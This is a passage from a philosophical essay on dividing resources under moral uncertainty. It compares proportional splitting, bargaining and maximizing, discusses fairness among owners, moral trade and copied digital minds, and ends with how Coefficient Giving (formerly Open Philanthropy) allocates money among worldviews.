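| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
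| Proportional splitting | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Equal shares | 50 / 50 | 67 / 33 | 91 / 9 |
| Credence-weighted minimax regret | 60 / 40 | 43 / 57 | 13 / 87 |

Subdividing A helps it under equal shares but harms it under My Favourite Theory and the regret rule. So someone who wanted A to win would describe it in as much detail as possible under equal shares, and as vaguely as possible under the other two rules.

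### Bargaining with a theory that counts twice

Bargaining starts with shares that match credences, but this doesn't prevent manipulation. The result depends on which version of Nash's formula the representatives use. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the symmetric version, which multiplies the representatives' gains together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt first raise each gain to the power of the credence in that representative's theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues say in a note that this difference is unimportant for their purposes. They don't test what happens when a theory is subdivided, so the calculations below are not theirs.

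Suppose that without a deal, the representatives need 12 of the 100 galaxies as a buffer between the two uses, and they divide the other 88 in proportion to the credences. A deal would free the 12. If A's use gains *x* of them and B's use gains *y*, the symmetric formula maximizes *xy*, so each gains 6.

If A has two versions, each version has its own representative, and both representatives value every galaxy that goes to happy lives. The formula now counts A's gain twice and maximizes *x*²*y*. The best division is 8 galaxies for A and 4 for B, which gives a product of 256, compared with 216 for an even division. B has lost two galaxies because the civilization described A in more detail.

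With credences as exponents, we maximize *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4, which gives A 7.2 galaxies and B 4.8. Dividing A into two versions with credence 0.3 each doesn't change these shares, because *x*^0.3 × *x*^0.3 is the same as *x*^0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence and contrast it with the behaviour of My Favourite Theory.

The same flaw affects Jane's choice between fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. When she is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the symmetric formula gives all her money to nets. If she splits total utilitarianism into two equally credible versions, about 1% of her money moves to fertility treatment. If she splits it into ten, 17% moves, and the anti-natalist's gain from the deal falls from 3 to about 0.8.

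Kaczmarek and colleagues could adopt the exponents. If Jane had equal credence in two theories, this would change nothing, and she would still fund only nets. But if she had 60% credence in total utilitarianism, the share for fertility treatment would rise from 12% to 17%. Credences would also affect the outcome twice, by determining both what each representative owns and how much bargaining power she has. In an ordinary market, owning more is usually enough of an advantage, so the analogy with property gives no obvious reason for the exponents, and a better reason to adopt them is that they avoid the effects of subdivision.

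### Who decides which theories get a share?

Even a rule that passes the subdivision test needs someone to decide which theories to include. Lloyd defines a moral theory as a maximally consistent set of moral propositions, and assumes for simplicity that people have ideal credences over such sets. Nobody has such credences. People list a few views they can name, and any view missing from the list gets no share. Open Philanthropy has to make this kind of choice when it decides which worldviews receive a budget.

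Including every theory has its own problems. Tarsney is sympathetic to the principle that everyone should give some credence to every claim that isn't a logical falsehood, even the claim that torturing babies for fun is always obligatory. But he thinks one's credence in that claim could be so close to zero that the claim isn't worth considering in practice.

That is a reasonable attitude to most decisions, but proportional splitting at the largest scale makes tiny credences matter. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, a theory that recommends cruelty would get ten million stars at one-in-a-million credence. A maximizer would give that theory nothing unless its stakes were enormous, because the cruelty would be a serious objection under A and probably under B. Proportional splitting ignores what other theories imply about how a share is used.

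Bargaining might reduce the cruelty, since the other representatives would give up something to prevent it. But if the cruel theory also values something less harmful, its representative could demand more of that in return. The theory could then gain more influence than its credence alone would give it, because its first choice is so terrible.

One answer is to ignore every theory below some threshold, such as 1%. This removes the cruel theory, but the split again depends on how theories are divided up. Suppose someone has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of ninety-eight versions of prioritarianism. If she ignores every theory below 1.5% and splits her resources among the rest, utilitarianism gets everything. Proportional splitting then has the same flaw that MacAskill found in My Favourite Theory.

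She could instead apply the threshold to uses of resources, and ignore any use backed by less than 1% of her credence. Dividing a theory into versions that recommend the same use would no longer matter. But if the ninety-eight versions favour slightly different uses, she has to decide which differences are large enough to count.

Another answer is to forbid any use of a galaxy that is worse than leaving it untouched, according to theories that together have at least 90% of the credence. This rule doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides the theories, and it doesn't lead to cycles, because it compares every use with the same baseline. But although the rule is meant to prevent atrocities, it can also suppress an ordinary minority view. If the civilization were 95% confident in B, on which an untouched galaxy is better than one full of people, the rule would forbid putting people in even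 the five galaxies that match A's credence.

Agreeing on a fixed list of theories before anyone knows how much each will receive prevents people from adding versions of a theory to increase its share. But the list may leave out the true theory. Tarsney points out that many societies accepted slavery and the abandonment of unwanted infants, and he infers that our descendants will probably find some of our beliefs perverse. He adds that the number of moral theories with active defenders is still growing. A civilization could reserve a share for theories nobody has thought of yet, but it would have little basis for choosing the size of that share and no theory to guide its use.

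### Shading the numbers

Credences are also easy to misreport. Suppose George, who is saving for his dream car, has $5,000 and 20% credence in Singer's view that he should give most of it away. Under proportional splitting, he owes $1,000 to charity. If he tells himself that his credence is only 10%, he owes $500. He need not be lying, because few people could say with confidence whether their credence in a demanding moral theory is 10% or 20%. But each percentage point costs him $50, so he has an incentive to settle on the lower figure.

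The temptation to exaggerate depends on the rule. Under proportional splitting, every exaggeration of a theory's credence shifts resources in proportion to its size, whereas under My Favourite Theory an exaggeration matters only if it produces a new favourite. Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness can distort the exchange rate between the theories' stakes as well as the credences. Even if everyone agrees that A is 90% likely, a supporter of B can secure all 100 galaxies by persuading them that B's stakes are more than nine times as high as A's.

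If the question were factual, the civilization could wait for the answer and reward people whose probabilities had been accurate. Tarsney notes that there is no comparable way to check the reliability of someone's moral judgments. He also cites evidence that people are overconfident about factual questions. When psychologists ask for a range that is 90% likely to contain a number, the number falls outside the range much more than 10% of the time. If people are equally overconfident about morality, even an honest report will tend to give the favourite theory too large a share. A person who reports 0.9 when her evidence supports 0.75 gives that theory 15 galaxies too many. This error affects My Favourite Theory less, since overconfidence doesn't usually change which theory seems most probable.

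A person could try to protect herself by stating her credences before she knows what they will be used for. That might have helped George before the charity's letter arrived, but it helps less when everyone already knows what each theory recommends.

A committee can also limit exaggeration by using the median of its members' credences instead of the average. Suppose ten people are dividing the galaxies according to their credences in A. Nine report 0.7, and the tenth has a credence of 0.6 and wants a 60–40 division. If she reports honestly, the average is 0.69, but if she claims to be certain that A is false, it falls to 0.63. The median stays at 0.7 whatever she reports. More generally, someone already below the median can't lower it by exaggerating. But this works neatly only with two theories. If three people are each certain of a different theory, the median credence in every theory is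 zero, so no theory gets a galaxy.

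## Is sharing among people the same as hedging one's own doubt?

A committee that disagrees about theory A is much like one person who is unsure about it. Both have to turn several competing moral views into a single decision about the same galaxies. William MacAskill built on this likeness in 2016, and he and his colleagues develop it as an analogy with social choice theory, which studies how to combine individuals' preferences into one ranking for a society. In the analogy, moral theories replace individuals, and choiceworthiness replaces individual welfare. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness then corresponds to utilitarianism, except that each theory counts in proportion to one's credence in it.

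### Theories as voters

The analogy is most useful for theories that only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Julia, a judge who is very confident that a murder suspect is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. A retrial would lead to an acquittal later, when a riot is much less likely. Julia has credence in three theories.

| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
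|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| A deontological theory | 0.31 | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

She should convict under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option. But a retrial is better than a conviction according to theories that together have 65% of her credence, and better than an acquittal according to theories that together have 69%. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other option in pairwise comparisons a Condorcet winner, and the voting systems they rate most highly always elect one if it exists.

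MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless reject these systems for moral uncertainty. Under any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, becoming more confident in a theory can lead a person to choose an option which that theory ranks lower. This matters more for moral uncertainty than for voting, because credences change whenever someone hears a good argument, while electorates rarely change size. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule, which also favours a retrial. Tarsney (2019) replies in *Normative uncertainty and social choice* that the Borda rule depends too much on how one counts the options, and proposes a Condorcet method that he thinks mostly escapes their objection.

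Voting theorists also like Condorcet methods because voters can rarely gain by lying. MacAskill and colleagues consider this irrelevant to moral uncertainty, since Julia already knows how each theory ranks her options.

These differences affect which formula to use, but people and theories also differ in why they should get a share. Someone who gets nothing can complain of unfair treatment, and she can also consent to getting less, while a theory can do neither. If a good argument reduces the civilization's credence in B to zero, B loses its share and nobody has a grievance. Killing everyone who believes in B would be an atrocity, even though it would also reduce B's share by headcount to zero.

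### Two cases

Suppose 100 people jointly own the 100 galaxies. Seventy are certain of A and thirty are certain of B. They appoint an outside planner who has only 20% credence in A. If she treats the owners as having equal claims, 70 galaxies go to the use A favors. If she hedges her own doubt by splitting the galaxies in proportion to her credences, only 20 go to that use.

Suppose instead that the planner and all the owners have 60% credence in A and 40% in B. The table shows how many galaxies go to A's use and B's use in each case when the stakes are equal.

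| Who decides, and how | Owners divided 70–30, planner 20% confident in A | Everyone 60% confident in A |
|---|---|---|
| The planner splits by her credences | 20 / 80 | 60 / 40 |
| The planner maximizes | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Each owner controls one galaxy and splits by her credences | 70 / 30 | 60 / 40 |
| Each owner controls one galaxy and maximizes | 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 |

The result depends heavily on who decides when the owners are divided, but only on the decision rule when they all have the same credences. If they all maximize, B's use gets nothing, but no owner can complain that the others ignored her view, because they all share it. So fairness gives them no reason to split the resources, although a rule for hedging might.

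Fairness becomes relevant again if people with the same credences disagree about which rule to follow. If fifty owners maximize and fifty split proportionally, A's use gets 50 galaxies from the maximizers and 30 from the splitters. The result is an 80–20 division, although everyone's credences are 60–40.

The planner might also treat the owners' beliefs as evidence. Learning that seventy people are certain of A might raise her credence in A from 20% to 50%, and hedging would then give A's use 50 galaxies. If she later learns that all seventy had the same teacher, her credence might fall back to 20%. Neither change affects the seventy owners' claim to 70 galaxies.

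### Why share with people who seem to be wrong?

By the planner's own credences, dividing the galaxies 70–30 has an expected score of 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38, compared with 80 for leaving them all wild. She needs a good reason to accept such a large loss.

One reason is that the galaxies belong to all the owners equally, so each has a claim to decide what happens to one. A related reason is legitimacy. The planner could tell the seventy that they are probably mistaken, but they think the same about her, and they never agreed to let her settle the question. If she thinks her arguments are better, she can try to persuade them.

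Sharing can also prevent conflict. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of taking control of the future and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so a fight has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't depend on. If the ecologists consider this about 60% as good as winning, both sides get 60 for certain.

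However, the wish to avoid war doesn't justify giving each person an equal share. Suppose the thirty owners who believe in B have most of the weapons. They would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would make ten galaxies useless to both sides. Fighting is then worth 0.4 × 90 = 36 galaxies to A's supporters and 0.6 × 90 = 54 to B's. Both sides would do better with any division that gives A's supporters between 36 and 46 galaxies, but equal shares per person would mean a 70–30 division, which gives B's supporters less than they could expect from a war. Tomasik accepts that compromises follow power. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, object that weighting people by their bargaining power comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to anyone who wants to help the weak.

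Sharing among people and hedging one's own doubt sometimes support the same division of resources. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that derive far more well-being from them than humans do, and 0.01% to humans. They suggest that ordinary humans might find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because the total would be so large. They recommend moving towards such an outcome to hedge against moral error, to recognize moral pluralism, and for strategic and political reasons. If value is proportional to resources under both theories, no division is close to the best outcome under both, and the planner has to decide which reason matters.

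The main objection to sharing is that the planner would help people do things she thinks are worthless or wrong. If filling a galaxy with happy lives is merely worthless, she loses the chance to use it better, but she may never have had a right to that chance. But if an owner wants to fill a galaxy with people in agony, those people have claims of their own, and an equal claim to resources doesn't include permission to torture anyone. Theory B is a harder case, because it might imply that destroying a wilderness is a serious wrong even though no person suffers. The planner can't stop everything that is wrong according to B without imposing B on the seventy owners who reject it.

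The planner might also doubt that people have equal claims to the galaxies, which is itself a moral view. If she has credence only in A and B, and neither gives any weight to fairness, she has no moral reason to share except to prevent a fight. If she gives some credence to equal claims, she has to weigh them against A and B, and she seems to face her original problem again. One answer is that people's claims determine who owns the galaxies before anyone asks how to use them. The planner would then hedge only with her own resources, and the other owners would decide about theirs. People usually treat property this way. For example, someone who doubts that her neighbour's hobbies are worthwhile doesn't conclude that she may spend her neighbour's money.

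### Real trades and imagined ones

People who have their own shares can also trade. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. His main example is Victoria, a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and her friend Paul, who gives 10% of his income to the global poor and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul gives up some convenience and secures several hundred dollars a year for the poor. Victoria, who cares somewhat about poverty but much more about animals, roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

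Trade is possible even between people who oppose each other directly. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. They agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which both support. This works even if each believes their own side spends money twice as effectively. Each then thinks the two original donations would together do as much good as $500 for their own side, so each should accept if a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own charity.

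This resembles the imagined bargain in which Jane funds malaria nets instead of fertility treatment and contraception. But a real trade has a default, which is what each person would do without a deal, and neither has to accept anything worse. Ord says in a note that moral uncertainty has no such default, so anyone modelling a bargain between theories has to stipulate one, called the disagreement point.

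Real trades also require trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord thinks the second is particularly hard to establish, since Paul himself may not know what he would have done. Somebody might even start eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. Jane's imagined bargain raises none of these problems.

However, no one consents to an imagined trade. If Paul comes to regret his diet, Victoria can point out that he agreed to it, although their deal lets either of them leave at any time. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose that a person should do what an imaginary parliament would decide, where each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The parliament may be a good way to find a compromise, but no one has actually agreed to its decision,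 so a person who ignores it breaks no promise.

Some trades between people have no counterpart in a single mind. Suppose someone is evenly divided between Victoria's moral view and Paul's. Giving to the poor is good on both views. Vegetarianism is good on Victoria's view and neutral on Paul's. Apart from what they would have to give up, this person has a reason to do both and nothing to negotiate. Victoria and Paul need a deal because each wants the other to make a sacrifice.

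Trade can also reduce the planner's loss from sharing. Suppose again that a sparsely settled galaxy is worth 0.8 on both theories. Without a deal, the divided owners get 70 on A and 30 on B. If they agree to settle every galaxy sparsely, they get 80 on both. The planner's expected score rises from 38 to 80, the same as if she had imposed B on everyone. In general, a deal that is better on both A and B is better in expectation for anyone whose credence is divided between them.

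She can't assume this if she takes other theories seriously. Ord accepts that a moral trade can make things worse according to people outside it, or according to the correct moral view if nobody in the trade holds it. He doubts that trade would usually do so, because he expects people's moral views to cluster near the truth.

### When every owner wants the same thing

Owners can also miss an opportunity that they all recognise. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, which only she values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so if they act alone, they all simulate themselves. If they all fund the shared good instead,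 each gets a million times as much of it as her own galaxy could provide, which makes her a thousand times better off by her own standards.

The same thing can happen with 100 owners who each have one galaxy. Suppose each owner values a galaxy of monuments to herself at 20 and a galaxy of happy lives at 1, no matter who owns the galaxy. If everyone builds monuments to herself, each gets 20. If everyone creates happy lives, each gets 100. But an owner who builds monuments while the other 99 create happy lives gets 119. Whatever the others do, she gets 19 more by building monuments, so without a way to enforce an agreement, they may all end up with 20.

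Economists call this free-riding. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for a good that people value for moral reasons, whoever provides it. The possible gain from pooling depends on how many people share control. If ten people owned ten galaxies each, each person would value the outcome at 200 if everyone built monuments and only 100 if everyone funded happy lives, so they would have no reason to make a deal. In this example, pooling is better only if there are more than twenty equal owners. Forethought therefore tentatively favours distributing power widely, together with a government that can tax people to fund what they jointly value. Its researchers found voluntary contracts harder to design than they had expected. People might even free-ride by altering themselves so that they no longer value the shared good.

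Forethought also describes how a single ruler could have the same incentive. If there are many distant civilizations whose decision-makers reason as she does, her choice to fund the shared good is evidence that they will fund it too. This gives her an incentive only if she treats such evidence as a reason to act, which many decision theorists think she should not do.

None of these owners is in moral doubt. They have equal shares, but if they cooperate, all 100 galaxies go to the same use, happy lives. They would have to decide whether to hedge only if they agreed to fund whatever is morally best and weren't sure what that was. If they all had 60% credence in A and 40% in B, they would face the same choice with their common fund as the original civilization did.

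Hedging within each person can also prevent such deals. Forethought points out that coordination makes no difference to people who spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goals, however much that spending achieves. Many people seem to do this today, since they rarely give a larger fraction to charity when they learn that it does more good than they thought. Forethought notes that such a person behaves as if two parts of her were bargaining, one that cares only about private goals and one that cares only about shared ones. If an owner devotes 40% of her galaxy to happy lives because she can't compare them with her monuments, she has no reason to raise that to 100% when ninety-nine others offer to do the same in return.

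Even successful cooperation may fund the wrong things. Forethought's examples include excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which would be worse than nothing, and huge nature preserves, which it considers worthless. On theory B, those preserves would be the best possible use of space. People might also cooperate in smaller groups. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to her nation a hundred times as much as the universal good. She does better by joining a billion fellow nationalists than all ten billion people, because the larger group is only ten times as big.

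### Counting people who can be copied

Giving each person an equal share requires a way to count people. Suppose the thirty owners who believe in B are digital minds, and each makes six copies of herself. B now has 210 supporters and A still has seventy, so a new division by headcount would cut A's share from 70 galaxies to 25. The planner's credence in A shouldn't change, because the copies have no evidence that the originals lacked.

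Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society has to either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Otherwise, whoever reproduces fastest could override everyone else's values. Shulman and Bostrom add that digital populations could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do over centuries.

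Ignoring the new minds would be an unfair way to solve this. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. But they don't think equal status always requires equal treatment, and they suggest that a society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. This would disadvantage the copies, who didn't choose how they were made.

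A society could instead give a person and all her copies one vote to share. But the copies may come to disagree, and a faction could evade the rule by designing new minds that are not copies of anyone. An online reply, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list as too conservative and anthropomorphic, as if they had adapted a declaration of human rights without noticing that its basic categories no longer apply.

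Giving every agent's preferences equal weight, whatever the agent is like, doesn't help either. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a mind with a complex psychology. A society therefore has to decide first which beings' preferences to include.

Guaranteed minimum shares would protect existing people without requiring an exact count of how many people will come later. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest at least a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for every person, and perhaps 10% for existing humanity as a whole. Such a guarantee makes sense for people because they would still have needs and claims if they became a tiny minority, whereas a theory has no similar claim to a minimum share when credence in it becomes tiny.

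Another option is to require anyone who creates a new mind to provide for it from her own share. The 210 supporters of B would then divide 30 galaxies among themselves, and A's share would stay at 70. Each of B's supporters would control only a seventh as much as each of A's, which is hard to reconcile with equal status. But if a galaxy has 100 billion stars, each supporter of B would still have about 14 billion.

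## How does a large foundation divide its money among worldviews?

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has divided a large budget among rival worldviews, or sets of assumptions, for about ten years. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Nobody is entitled to a share of this money on behalf of a worldview, so the foundation splits it mainly because it is unsure which worldview is right.

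### What a worldview contains

In its 2016 statement, Open Philanthropy explained that uncertainty about which worldview is right combines uncertainty about facts, morality and method, such as whether to trust a calculation based mostly on guesses. A worldview is therefore more than a moral theory. Two people who both want to maximize total welfare might fund different things because one thinks philanthropists can reduce the risk of human extinction and the other thinks nobody can predict the effects of trying.

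People with different moral theories can also share a worldview. In January 2018, Open Philanthropy considered two questions: whether animals matter and whether the long-term future matters most. The answers could combine in four ways, but the foundation expected to work with only three worldviews, because people focused on the long-term future would fund much the same work whether or not they cared about animals.

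Coefficient Giving now lists four worldviews. The Global Health and Wellbeing worldview prioritises measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people. The Global Catastrophic Risk worldview focuses on preventing unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm. The Scientific and Technological Progress worldview favours discoveries whose benefits compound, and the Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to animals. Only the last is defined mainly by whose welfare counts, while the others differ at least as much in their standards of evidence and time horizons.

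### Separate buckets

The foundation's estimates for chickens show why it didn't want to compare all grants on one scale. In 2016 it estimated that campaigns against cages could provide the equivalent of a year of chicken life for one cent, while the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. If a chicken year and a human year count equally, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human year counts 100 times as much, they still do 100 times as much good, and if chickens don't matter, they do none. Only a narrow range of values for a chicken year relative to a human year would make the two options roughly equal.

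The result also depends on the unit used to measure value. Suppose a donor has 10% credence that a chicken's year is worth 1% of a human's, and 90% credence that it is worth a billionth. If the donor measures value in human years, a chicken's year is worth about 0.1% of a human's on average, and the campaigns do ten times as much good as the malaria charity. If the donor measures it in chicken years, a human year is worth 100 on the first view and a billion on the second, so the malaria charity does far more good on average. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), Karnofsky, who led the foundation at the time, complained that whatever figure a funder picks for such an uncertain quantity "ends up taking over the whole model".

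Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan divided the money into "buckets", each with its own standards for judging grants and for deciding whether to spend now or save. It called equal buckets, the simplest version, "blunt and unprincipled". It preferred to start from the credibility of each worldview, perhaps measured by the probability that one would endorse it after long reflection, and then adjust for the stakes. Suppose one worldview has 80% credence and another has 20%, but the second offers opportunities 1,000 times as good if it is correct. Someone maximizing expected value would value a dollar spent on the second 250 times as highly. The foundation would give the second worldview more than 20% of the money, but not all of it.

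The foundation also wanted to respect deals that supporters of different worldviews might make with each other. For example, the long-term bucket might get more money if the risk of civilization collapsing within a century turned out to be high, and less if it was low. The foundation would even honour deals they would have made before anyone knew which causes offered good opportunities.

The foundation's tentative plan gave at least half the money to the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which helps people in need without relying on speculative arguments. The 10% came from Karnofsky's intuitions rather than anyone's credence in a worldview. He felt that he would fall short of his own moral standards if he gave almost nothing to proven ways of helping the poor. He also thought that, without this allocation, a version of himself less immersed in subjects like the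 risks of advanced AI would instinctively distrust him. In his view, less than 1% would clearly be too little and more than 50% too much.

### Exceptional opportunities

The 2018 update also proposed an "outlier opportunities" principle. If a grant would do an exceptional amount of good on one plausible worldview, the foundation should make it even if that means giving up an ordinary amount of good on another.

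In its example, a funder has $100 million. Campaigns for chickens improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, and GiveWell's top charities improve a year of human life for $500. If a year of chicken life counts for 0.5% of a year of human life, the campaigns are 2,500 times as good, so a maximizer gives them all the money. Then the funder discovers a treatment for a rare disease that could improve two million years of human life for $1 million. This is 1,000 times as good as the usual charities for humans but less than half as good as the campaigns, so the maximizer turns it down, even though the funder should pay for it under the principle.

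If the foundation funded it, the animal-inclusive worldview would achieve 1% less than it could. On the human-centred worldview, that $1 million would do ten times as much good as the whole $100 million would do through GiveWell's charities. Each comparison is made within a single worldview, so the principle needs no exchange rate between them, which probably explains much of its appeal. But it sets no threshold for how exceptional an opportunity must be, and the foundation admitted that it was unclear how to apply the principle. The first money spent on almost any worldview might qualify, since it pays for staff and the best grants.

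### How the reasons have changed

In 2016, the foundation gave diminishing returns as its first reason for splitting its money. Its second reason was that people with different values who were behind a "veil of ignorance", not yet knowing how much money each would have, might agree that anyone who became much richer than the rest would put some money into everyone's favourite causes.

The foundation estimates that ten times as much money does only twice as much good, which makes an agreement to share the money attractive. Suppose one of ten people, each equally likely, will control all the money, and a tenth of it does 1 unit of good for any of their causes. Without an agreement, each person has a one in ten chance of getting 2 units for their cause, or 0.2 on average. If they agree to divide the money equally, each cause gets 1 unit for certain. But if returns were linear, the winner's cause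 would get 10 units without an agreement, so each person's average would also be 1. The agreement would then remove risk without raising anyone's average, so this argument also depends mostly on diminishing returns.

The current statement leaves out the veil of ignorance. Coefficient Giving now thinks its most compelling reason for diversifying is that moral frameworks may have no common scale, though it accepts that this is controversial. Diminishing returns come second. The remaining reasons are practical. With staff already working in several areas, the foundation can expand quickly if it changes its mind, and lessons from one area, such as global health, can help in another, such as biosecurity. The foundation also thinks that a variety of causes attracts staff with different perspectives, who can notice one another's blind spots.

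This change of order affects how much each worldview should get. If diminishing returns are the reason for splitting, a worldview's share should rise with its stakes. If there is no common scale, nobody can compare the stakes, and the foundation says it generally allocates money according to how credible or well supported it finds each worldview. That is close to proportional splitting, but the foundation doesn't say shares should equal credences or claim to have a precise formula. The practical reasons favour having some programme in each area, but a small one might be enough.

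The foundation also presents a case against splitting its money. With perfect information, it might find that one worldview offered far better opportunities than the rest, and splitting would then reduce its impact. It replies that more information can't settle disagreements about values, and accepts that it won't maximize impact by any single standard. It exempts small donors and people with more conviction from this advice.

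Coefficient Giving has no formula, though it has had time to develop one. Its *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* (2018) described the work of setting priorities between causes as "quite complex" and likely to take many years.

### Where the money has gone

The foundation has recently published several totals, but it groups them by programme, so they don't match the four worldviews. A dash means the foundation gave no comparable figure.

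| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (projected) |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million (by September) |
| People and farm animals | – | over $400 million | – |
| GiveWell's recommendations | – | – | $1 billion (committed) |
| All giving | – | over $1 billion | $2 billion (projected) |

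The first two rows come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026, the foundation committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. The third row comes from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). It combines at least three worldviews, since it covers housing reform, medical research, malaria and chickens.

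AI and biosecurity together received about $416 million in 2025, or roughly 40% of the total. It is unclear whether this falls short of the 50% that the foundation once expected to give to the long-term future, because the published categories leave nearly $200 million unexplained. The 2026 figures are even harder to reconcile, since AI, biosecurity and GiveWell alone add up to more than the $2 billion projection reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The totals probably mix commitments with payments spread over several years, so they are a better guide to trends than to exact shares.

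Coefficient Giving's AI budget is on course to grow sixfold in two years, although its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the budget might not rise dramatically in 2026. The foundation first planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. GiveWell reported that this would be a little over 10% of the foundation's giving, about the share planned for straightforward charity in 2018. Seven months later, the foundation raised the commitment to $1 billion.

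The foundation made this increase mainly because it expects much more money from its founders and other donors in future, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It describes the increase as a one-off surge and doesn't attribute it to finding global health more credible than before. AI funding has grown because the foundation believes AI could transform the world within a few years, and because there are more promising grants to make. That belief might make the catastrophic-risk worldview more credible, since worldviews include factual beliefs, but a foundation that divided its money strictly in proportion to each worldview's credibility would ignore the supply of grants.

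Within global health, the foundation behaves more like a maximizer. It used to require each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It has halved that requirement, which for health programmes means saving a year of healthy life for $100. GiveWell has lowered its threshold from eight times its benchmark to six. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that this may allow about $90 million of extra grants this year. Coefficient Giving tries to keep the two thresholds level, because otherwise it could do more good by moving money to whichever had the higher one.

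The foundation relies much more on judgment when it divides money between worldviews. Berger's letter describes equalizing the value of the last dollar within causes and "sometimes across" them, but the foundation still faces some zero-sum choices between worldviews. The boundaries between worldviews are also disputed. Berger considers GiveWell's safer, evidence-backed grants a modestly valuable extra form of worldview diversification, while a colleague thinks comparing thresholds already accounts for these grants' advantages.

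### Protection against one's own mistakes

One moral philosopher defends dividing the money as a safeguard against the funder's own mistakes. Maximizing might suit an ideal agent, the philosopher argues, but a fallible funder should split its money among several imagined sub-agents, roughly in proportion to the credibility of their worldviews. One sub-agent might spend its share on shrimp welfare, another on the long-term future, and another on the most reliable ways of helping people today. No single calculation then determines how the whole budget is spent, and if a worldview never deserved funding, only its share is wasted. Dividing the money this way also protects against the moral errors of common sense.

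The philosopher thinks speculative arguments can justify adding causes to the list, but not staking everything on one cause. A notorious example of staking everything is a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Someone who maximizes expected value should accept, because the average result is 2% better than refusing. If she accepted ten such gambles in a row, the world would have about a 1 in 840 chance of surviving.

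A maximizer could answer that she already allows for her mistakes. Suppose she calculates that one cause does ten times as much good per dollar as another, but thinks there is a 30% chance that she is wrong and the first does no good. The first cause is still seven times as good in expectation, so she gives it all the money. To justify a split, the philosopher has to doubt that people can correct their calculations accurately. That doubt is reasonable when one cause looks thousands of times better than the rest, since a large overestimate is one of the most likely reasons a cause would look that good.

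Splitting limits the damage from overestimating a worldview's credibility. The error misplaces only a matching share of the budget, whereas it could lead a maximizer to misplace all of hers. But splitting also limits the benefits, because a neglected worldview with 5% credence gets about 5% of the money even if it is true and enormously important.

The philosopher adds that an individual might do best by giving everything to a neglected cause, because this diversifies society's giving. One reader suggests that the same could apply to Coefficient Giving, whose spending in 2025 was about 0.001% of the world's economic output. Comparing the foundation with the whole world economy seems too broad, because it is a major funder in small fields such as farm animal welfare, where its choices can determine what gets done.

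Buckets in one foundation also share the same leaders, who may make the same mistake in several of them. Having many independent funders would reduce this risk. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that it wants global health to depend less on any single funder, including itself, partly to leave room for independent judgment and avoid groupthink.

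### Should it estimate more?

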